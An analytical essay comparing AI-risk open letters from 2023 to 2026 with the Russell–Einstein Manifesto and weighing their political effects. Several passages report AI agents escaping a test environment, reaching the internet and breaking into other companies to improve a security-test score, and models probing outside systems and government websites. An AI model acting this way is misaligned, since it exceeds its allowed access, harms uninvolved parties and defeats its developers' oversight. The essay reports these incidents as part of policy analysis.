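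Two more appeals followed in the autumn of 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations on 22 September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out a month later. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

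In July 2026 participants in an assembly at the Vatican adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, and the elimination of nuclear weapons. They also said that no organisation should let AI systems improve themselves fully automatically unless people could monitor and halt the process.

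Twelve days later, employees of the leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such work.

| Statement | Date | Length | Signatories | Countries represented | Main demand | Standing forum that followed |
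|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | 9 July 1955 | About 1,100 words | 11, mostly Nobel laureates in science | 6, none of them the Soviet Union | Settle disputes peacefully and hold a conference of scientists | Pugwash conferences |
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | About 600 words | 31,810, including academics and company heads | No count published | Six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | None |
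| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | 22 words | Hundreds of AI scientists, company heads and other public figures | No count published; China and Russia among them | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | None |
| Red Lines call | 22 September 2025 | About 180 words | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | At least 15, including China | International agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026 | A series of workshops |
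| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | 30 words, plus an introduction | More than 134,000, from scientists to celebrities and the public | No count published | Conditional ban on developing superintelligence | None |
| Rome Declaration | 16 July 2026 | About 1,000 words | More than 200 laureates, AI experts, nuclear experts and others | No count published | Nuclear disarmament, a treaty on AI in nuclear command, and a coordinated AI slowdown | Second assembly in two years |
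| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | About 160 words | More than 1,300 AI company employees, some anonymous | Staff of mostly American companies | American support for tools to pace automated AI research | None known |

### The precedents that organisers named

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known comparison with atomic scientists. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". The release also quoted Oppenheimer. Hendrycks was acknowledging a debt to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, not to Russell. Their conversations were secret, and the Franck Report, in which some of them urged restraint, reached the Secretary of War only about a month before the first test. Hendrycks wanted people to discuss the danger before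 anyone had built the thing they feared, which was no longer possible for nuclear weapons when the manifesto appeared in 1955.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain genetic experiments drew up rules for resuming them safely. Asilomar is a closer precedent for the pause letter than the manifesto is, because the Asilomar scientists were restricting their own research, while the manifesto's signatories did not control any hydrogen bombs.

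The Red Lines organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that rivals could agree during the Cold War, and suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for inspectors. Pugwash's admirers give it some credit for both treaties, but the organisers don't mention Pugwash.

The superintelligence statement follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement more closely than it follows the manifesto. The Center introduced its sentence as a "succinct statement" meant to create common knowledge of "the growing number of experts and public figures" who shared its concern. FLI introduced the superintelligence statement in nearly the same words, but changed what the experts and public figures agreed about. The Center also says in its newsletter that the superintelligence statement builds on earlier letters, including the Center's own.

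*Pacing the Frontier* names no historical model, although some signatories used nuclear analogies in their personal comments. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, and Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI systems that build better AI systems to a runaway chain reaction. Both were describing the technology, so neither remark shows that the organisers had studied how physicists campaigned.

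The Rome declaration, by contrast, closes with Russell's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", and credits Russell and Einstein by name. Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports that the Nobel physicist David Gross repeated the line at the signing. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) says that Pugwash was an organising partner, so the organisation that grew out of the manifesto helped to produce a successor to it.

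### Laureates and founders of the field

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety emphasised its signatories' knowledge of AI more than their general fame. Computer science has no Nobel Prize, so the center's press release listed three winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, along with people who had written standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio's work on neural networks underlies current AI, and the 2023 signatories as a group had a better claim to expertise than Russell's, few of whom had special knowledge of fallout.

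The Red Lines organisers sought signatories from outside AI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) describes the signatories as "expanding beyond the AI scientific community" to economics, human rights and diplomacy. Ten Nobel laureates had signed by the launch, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. Hinton, who had won the physics prize in 2024, was one of the few whose Nobel was for work on AI. Laureates from other fields could say that the matter deserved a government's attention, but a minister would still have to ask someone else whether the danger was real.

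This use of laureates looks like Russell's, but campaigns on many subjects recruit laureates, and the organisers of the 2023 and 2025 statements don't say they took the idea from him. The resemblance was deliberate in Rome, where the organisers built the whole event around laureates. More than a dozen of them signed there, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026).

### Builders warning about their own work

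Many signatories of the AI statements build the technology they are warning about, which was much less true of the manifesto. Only one of its eleven signatories, Rotblat, had worked on the Manhattan Project, although people often remember the manifesto as a warning from the makers of the bomb.

Everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked for an AI company. The list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They were still a small minority of the staff. In thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn on the day of publication:

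| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known people signed.

The Franck Report of 1945, in which scientists on a weapons project asked their own government for international control, is a better historical match for this letter. The letter can also be compared with the Göttingen Declaration, whose signatories promised not to work on nuclear weapons. The AI employees made no such promise, explaining that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That is a serious reason, but it means they kept doing the work they had warned about, whereas Adenauer risked losing the Göttingen physicists' help with nuclear weapons.

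### Speaking for the species

The Center for AI Safety's sentence is as stark as Russell's appeal to a species in danger, since it names extinction outright. The pause letter is closer to Russell in style. It contains a string of questions, including whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This recalls the manifesto's question about putting an end to the human race, but anyone writing about a threat to everybody is likely to use such phrases without copying them.

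Later statements gave extinction less prominence. FLI's superintelligence statement mentions it in the introduction, at the end of a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete, but not in the demand. The Red Lines text and *Pacing the Frontier* do not mention it. Russell had appealed to people as members of a species to bridge political divisions, but by 2025 organisers seem to have found that a wider range of people would sign if the text left out extinction.

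### Opponents on one list

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried hardest to get signatories from across the political spectrum in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It also names a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. In its newsletter, FLI asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter.

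Russell reasoned the same way when he sought signatories with "no common political complexion". But the opponents FLI brought together were mostly Americans from rival parties, while the danger Russell described came from a conflict between states. Signatures from Bannon and Rice may reassure a senator that the issue isn't partisan, but they can't persuade an official in Beijing that it isn't an American concern.

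*Pacing the Frontier* came closer to Russell's balance, because its signatories work for several of the companies whose competition they blame for the speed of AI development. Meta's leaders had been absent from the 2023 statement, but Meta's chief AI scientist signed this one. Mowshowitz found only xAI, Elon Musk's company, conspicuously missing. However, nearly all the signatories work for employers in the same country.

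### Fewer words, fewer objections

Russell negotiated footnotes with Muller and Joliot-Curie. Organisers of AI statements could hardly do that with thousands of people, so most shortened the text instead.

FLI's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several heads of AI groups. Other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Its 600 words cover propaganda, lost jobs, watermarks and legal liability as well as the pause, which gave signatories plenty to disagree with. FLI soon had to explain why some of them were hedging, and replied that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published two months later, gave signatories much less to object to. It contained no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred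 could sign it alongside someone who thought extinction likely.

Russell's "might possibly" had worked the same way on a smaller scale. But he also gave his reasons, so readers could check his argument from the Bikini test to fallout. The 2023 sentence gives no argument, so readers who doubt it can judge it only by who signed it.

The employees' letter of 2026 is carefully vague. Mowshowitz, who supports it, says it gained wider appeal because the organisers asked for preparations without asking anyone to slow down yet, said "pacing" where others had said "pause", and did not spell out the worst outcomes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, objected to this vagueness, especially the opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying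 civilisation was 2 to 20 per cent or above 90, and that nobody would describe a bridge that way if its engineers disagreed like that.

Soares has a point about candour, but a text that satisfied him would have had far fewer signatories from inside the companies. The Red Lines organisers made a similar trade-off when they offered examples of possible prohibitions, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, but said that the campaign does not endorse any particular one. Siegbahn complained in 1955 that a resolution every leader could accept would achieve little, and his objection applies at least as well to a call for red lines without specifying them.

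### The call to meet

The manifesto's call for a conference had the most lasting result, but most AI statements include no such call. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and the superintelligence statement do not propose a meeting. The pause letter called for companies and experts to develop safety rules together, but did not propose a meeting to start the work.

In their text, the Red Lines organisers only ask governments to reach an agreement, but they also convened people themselves. They report holding six workshops in five countries within six months, with officials, researchers and staff of AI companies. They say the same six areas of risk, from cyberattacks to loss of control, "surfaced independently" at every workshop. The same campaign ran all six, so some of this consensus may have come from the organisers.

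In Rome the meeting came before the declaration, as Joliot-Curie had wanted in 1955. Participants spent two days in panels and working groups at the papal gardens in Castel Gandolfo and launched the declaration on the third. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes a similar process at an earlier assembly in Chicago in July 2025, which ended with a declaration on nuclear war.

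The choice of host also recalls Pugwash. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel physicist quoted in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), thought the Vatican had gathered a range of people that arguably nobody else could have. The Vatican's reputation helped the organisers in Rome, whereas Eaton's had become a burden to Pugwash.

### Thousands of names, including chief executives

The length of the signatory lists does little to weaken the analogy. Most readers notice only the famous names at the top, which serve much the same purpose as those on Russell's statement. The thousands of other names make the pause letter and the superintelligence statement look more like Pauling's petition against nuclear tests. Long lists are also harder to verify, because an organiser cannot know everyone on them. FLI admitted that pranksters had added false names to the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety checked its signatories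 by email or through personal contact.

Anonymity is a bigger departure from the manifesto. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the first day's list (akrolsmir, 2026). Russell's method depended entirely on names, and an anonymous signature adds only to the total. Some of these employees presumably feared trouble at work or online, which would mean the subject was still risky to raise even in companies whose leaders raised it themselves.

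The AI statements differ most clearly from the manifesto in having company heads among their signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Fortune (2023) lists the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture among the early signatories of the pause letter. Scientists wrote the manifesto for the governments that owned the bombs. The nearest equivalent in 1955 would have been Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission signing beside Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme. An executive who warns of extinction is partly warning about their own company's product, so readers may wonder whether the aim is to impress investors or to shape regulation. But executives also know things that outsiders don't, and they are admitting to a danger that a company would normally play down. Muller would probably have welcomed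 their names, since he wanted signatories whom the powerful already trusted.

### A forecast without a Bikini test

In 2023 no AI system had done anything comparable to Hiroshima or Castle Bravo, and the signatories of the AI risk statements were warning about systems that did not exist. This weakens the analogy, but less than it first appears, because the manifesto's signatories were also forecasting in 1955. They reasoned from a known explosion to a war that had not happened and that could end the human race.

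The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had much better grounds for its forecast than AI risk statements have for theirs, because physicists such as Bethe and Rotblat could work out a bomb's effects from known physics and measured fallout. AI researchers have no accepted formula for calculating, from an AI system's measured abilities, the chance that it will escape control and kill everyone.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, all to improve their score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the companies as Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Employees released *Pacing the Frontier* a week later. As with the *Lucky Dragon*, a test had gone beyond its planned limits and harmed people who had no part in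 it. The incident was new evidence that one step in the feared sequence, an AI system acting outside its developers' control, could happen. But nobody could use it to estimate the danger to the world the way Rotblat had used the ash.

### Experts who disagree

Russell claimed that the best authorities were unanimous, and even Bohr and Adrian, who refused to sign, thought the danger was obvious.

AI researchers have disagreed about the danger itself. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who has long argued in public that fears of extinction are misplaced. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that his name was missing from the 2023 statement. FLI called the prospect of human-level AI "a polarizing issue even for scientists who work on AI every day". This difference from 1955 weakens the analogy more than any other. The manifesto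 drew much of its force from the claim that political opponents who understood the weapon agreed about it, and no AI organiser can honestly claim the same.

FLI's superintelligence statement gets around the lack of agreement among experts by making agreement a condition for going ahead, whereas Russell had used it as a reason to act. The proposed ban would stay in force as long as experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be safe. People who think the technology is harmless would object that this gives a minority of pessimists a veto, but the proposal can at least work while experts are divided.

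### Names from the rival state

The 2023 extinction statement and the Red Lines list both did better than the 1955 manifesto at attracting signatories from a rival power, though a shortage of Chinese names is a common complaint about Western statements on AI. Russell had no Soviet signatories. The leading names on the extinction statement include two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Red Lines list has Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Several Chinese institutes and the AI developer Z.ai signed as organisations.

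*Pacing the Frontier* did worse because it came from mostly American companies and asked only the American government for help. Signatures also matter less than regular contact with people a rival government listens to, which the manifesto did not provide before 1957.

### Where a bomb and an AI system differ

The AI statements also differ from the manifesto in the danger they address. A hydrogen bomb does nothing until a government decides to use it, whereas signatories of AI statements fear, among other things, a system that acts against its owner's wishes. Churchill's answer to the bomb, deterrence, works because governments can choose not to fire. It offers no protection against a system that nobody controls. In principle this should make agreement easier, since every owner is in danger from its own system. FLI argued in 2023 that nobody "wins" by releasing such a system first. But a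 company or government that believes it can keep control still has a reason to race.

AI risk statements also differ from the manifesto in the benefits they describe. Nearly every longer statement begins or ends by promising great good from the technology, which nobody expected of the hydrogen bomb. Banning the bomb would have deprived its owners of military power, but banning advanced AI might also mean giving up medicines and income, and opponents can describe any delay as a harm in itself. This makes the signatories' task harder than Russell's and partly explains why they speak of pauses, conditions and pacing, while he could ask mankind to renounce war.

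Governments also need a way to see what the other side is doing. A company can train an AI system in an ordinary-looking data centre, which is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test in the air. A similar problem kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. In 2023 FLI proposed using the amount of computation as a rough measure of a system's power, and tracking large pools of computing capacity. Three years later the employees of the leading companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace development.

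## What have AI risk statements achieved?

AI risk statements have helped get heads of government to discuss the danger, and one of them probably influenced the British institute that now tests AI systems for the state. But no statement has achieved the main thing its signatories asked for. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI became an election issue in the United States. Both followed a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, so the statements were only part of the cause.

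### From one sentence to Bletchley Park

The clearest chain of events starts with the one-sentence statement about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said almost at once that reports of existential risk would worry people, and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at the issue very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn.

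Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also took up the sentence, reading it to the European Parliament in September. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs extreme risks, notes how quickly the subject reached the White House, Downing Street and the Parliament. On 26 October Sunak quoted the sentence in a speech, told people not to lose sleep over the risk for now, and announced an AI Safety Institute. The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The institute started work that month, and a later British government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

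Much of this was already under way before the statement. The British government had announced a taskforce on large AI models, from which the institute later grew, in March 2023. In April it promised the taskforce £100 million, partly so that Britain would have its own capability. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the communiqué from that meeting mentioned existential threats. Sunak therefore had the money, the organisation and the interest before the statement appeared, and eight days is very little time to think of a summit and clear it with allies.

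The statement probably influenced the emphasis of British AI policy most. It gave Sunak a short quotation from people who obviously knew the subject, and made it easier for a prime minister to mention extinction without sounding eccentric. Britain would probably have had a taskforce anyway, and perhaps a summit, but it is much less certain that the taskforce would have turned so fully from building British AI to testing everyone's.

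### What the signatories asked for

| Statement | Main demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, or a moratorium | No pause in 2023 and no moratorium |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Bletchley summit and British institute, but no treaty on the risk |
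| Red Lines call, September 2025 | International agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026 | No agreement, with less than four weeks left |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional ban on developing superintelligence | No ban |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to pace automated AI research | A voluntary accord between the White House and American companies |

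No leading company stopped training in response to the pause letter, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk signed it and launched xAI within months.

The Red Lines call is the easiest to judge because its organisers set a deadline. On 30 November 2026, governments were still at the proposal stage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hassabis that day endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. That principle resembles a red line, and a pact may follow, but almost certainly not by the organisers' deadline.

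The one-sentence statement of May 2023 achieved the most, partly because its request was the most modest. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. A government can make something a priority by holding a summit, and nobody can say exactly when it has failed to do so. The pause letter called for a pause of at least six months, so anyone could see by the autumn of 2023 that it had failed.

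### Public opinion

Many Americans were worried about AI before the 2023 statement came out. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, and presented the statement as affirming existing public concern.

In December 2022, 38 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 50 per cent in June 2025. The rise came in the eight months that included both 2023 statements. But ChatGPT also spread and GPT-4 was released in those months, and Pew asked about daily life, so the rise can't be credited to warnings about extinction.

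Some campaigners have concluded that such warnings don't work well on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of existential risk "has not produced sustained mobilization". They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they had no obvious motive to play down an argument their own side favours.

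A year later, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, voters who feared a rogue superintelligence could say yes to it, and so could voters who objected to the electricity and water that a local data centre would use.

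### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that it would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation and racial or sexual bias. The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a milder complaint from a House of Lords committee, which said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The same article adds a complaint from poorer countries that wealthy countries' fear of a future disaster can be used to justify more investment while people elsewhere already suffer from the technology.

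The Center for AI Safety had said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt. But the critics' charge is about how the statement affects readers' attention, and researchers can test that.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. The 10,800 participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone. Depending on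 the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment.

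The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Its participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential disaster, whatever they had read.

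This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias, but it doesn't settle the matter for institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a minister has limited time, and two days at a summit on catastrophic risk leave less of it for biased welfare software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction and says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites scholars who think that influential governance agendas have made well-documented harms less visible. Nobody has run a comparable test on ministries or grant-makers.

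### Who is willing to speak?

The Center for AI Safety wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about, and talking about them has clearly become easier. In 2023 it was news that company heads had signed a sentence about extinction. In July 2026 more than a thousand of their employees signed their own letter, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge", as the Center had hoped its own statement would.

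Researchers still disagree about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk. One respondent said that people dismiss it as impossible, while another said that corporations misusing AI are a more pressing danger than an evil AI.

Speaking out can still be unpleasant. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public message that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Employees may also find it easier to warn the public than to persuade their managers. *September 2026 US Tech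 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

American politicians also became much more willing to discuss the subject. By mid-September, Barack Obama was telling Democrats with presidential hopes to prepare a clear plan for AI, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon were due to speak at the same AI conference. But the people delivering the warning did not gain the same acceptance. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with the leaders of AI companies and had come to see them as a political liability.

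### The company heads call for a slowdown

The first responses to the employees' letter were friendly but vague. OpenAI agreed that pacing development might be necessary and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

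The government preferred to work in private. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in early August the White House was discussing secret safety measures with the companies while members of Congress criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. That month it also completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

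Then, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access to its systems. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct. Of the three, only Altman matched the promise about evaluators. Musk had signed the pause letter of 2023, which Berkowitz overlooks in saying that he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

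Some action followed. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord committed their companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

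The accord is voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, speaking at the ceremony, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Republican senators had meanwhile blocked attempts to hurry two AI safety bills through the Senate. California passed laws that month, including frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

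On 30 November the company heads tried again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new federal law and no real enforcement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

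### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump's language also changed that autumn, though less than a comparison of two quotations suggests. In mid-September he called the warnings a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". On 19 September he promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder" the industry's growth. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that by 9 November he was saying in a television interview that the risks were manageable and that he did not object to guardrails. He was also willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, as long as the United States did not end up a distant second to China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026) that it was still unclear what kind of measures he would accept.

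But he had said something similar before he said "hoax". *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026), published on 13 September, already described him in its headline as "not against some guardrails", so the change may have been mostly in tone. It also came days after an election in which his party lost both houses of Congress and many voters named AI as a reason. That would be enough to explain the change without any open letter.

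Supporters of regulation now have enough votes to pass a bill, but probably not enough to override a veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light-touch regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

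The federal body that works on AI standards may also be losing some of its political independence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Even if an institute survives a change in the government's attitude, it can find it harder to publish unwelcome results.

### Marketing, self-protection or a real warning?

In the best-known accusation, Sacks says the companies want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself. He argues that audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a big company with one family of models can afford them, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Others suspect advertising, since saying that a product might escape human control implies that it is extremely powerful.

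There are grounds for suspicion. In the month he signed the extinction statement, Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly withdrew the threat, as DW reported. This is what one would expect from an executive who likes regulation in general but dislikes any that binds him. A slowdown is also most attractive to whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

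However, some of the companies' recent behaviour has cost them money. Altman put off OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do. OpenAI withheld a finished model, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by six weeks. Four subscribers also filed a proposed class action over the promises to slow down, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating. Marketing doesn't usually require any of this. The accusation of marketing also fits many signatories badly. Academics who signed in 2023 had no AI company to protect, and Coxon gave up his job to say that his employers were behaving irresponsibly.

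On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace development without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". They have since partly met his challenge, but he repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. He has some grounds for doing so, because a six-week delay is short, outsiders have to take the reasons for it largely on trust, and a company can slow down for a while and still want rules that hurt its smaller rivals.

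The warning could be sincere and the proposed rules could still favour large companies. Whether AI might escape control does not depend on who profits from saying so. Suspicion is better directed at the details of a law, such as which developers it covers and who picks the auditors. Exempting small models would answer Sacks's complaint about cost, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller systems, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

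People who distrust the companies also draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants the government to leave the industry alone. Karpf thinks Amodei's warning is a reason to stop trusting him and his competitors with so much power, and wants regulation they do not write. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that the plan is too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take a deal with China and many years of slowdown, starting with a pause as soon as possible.

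### Signatures or rogue agents?

Statements on AI risk have mostly appeared just after alarming events, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the events themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the pause letter. The employees' letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during a test, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had got into or probed American and Australian government websites. OpenAI paused its training after that disclosure.

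The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which had a long and politically varied list of signatories, comes closest to testing whether signatures can lead to regulation without an incident. Eleven months later, Congress had still not imposed any rules. This suggests that signatures alone do not move American legislators. The Democratic senator Mark Warner told ABC News, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." But one case can't prove much, especially since Congress rarely regulates technology at all. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety, for example, has stalled repeatedly.

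Amodei's account of why he changed his mind also suggests that events moved him more than statements did. He had signed statements before, and Anthropic had long argued for regulation. The first reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for going further is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Similarly, fallout had already caused much of the fear about nuclear weapons before Russell called his press conference in 1955.

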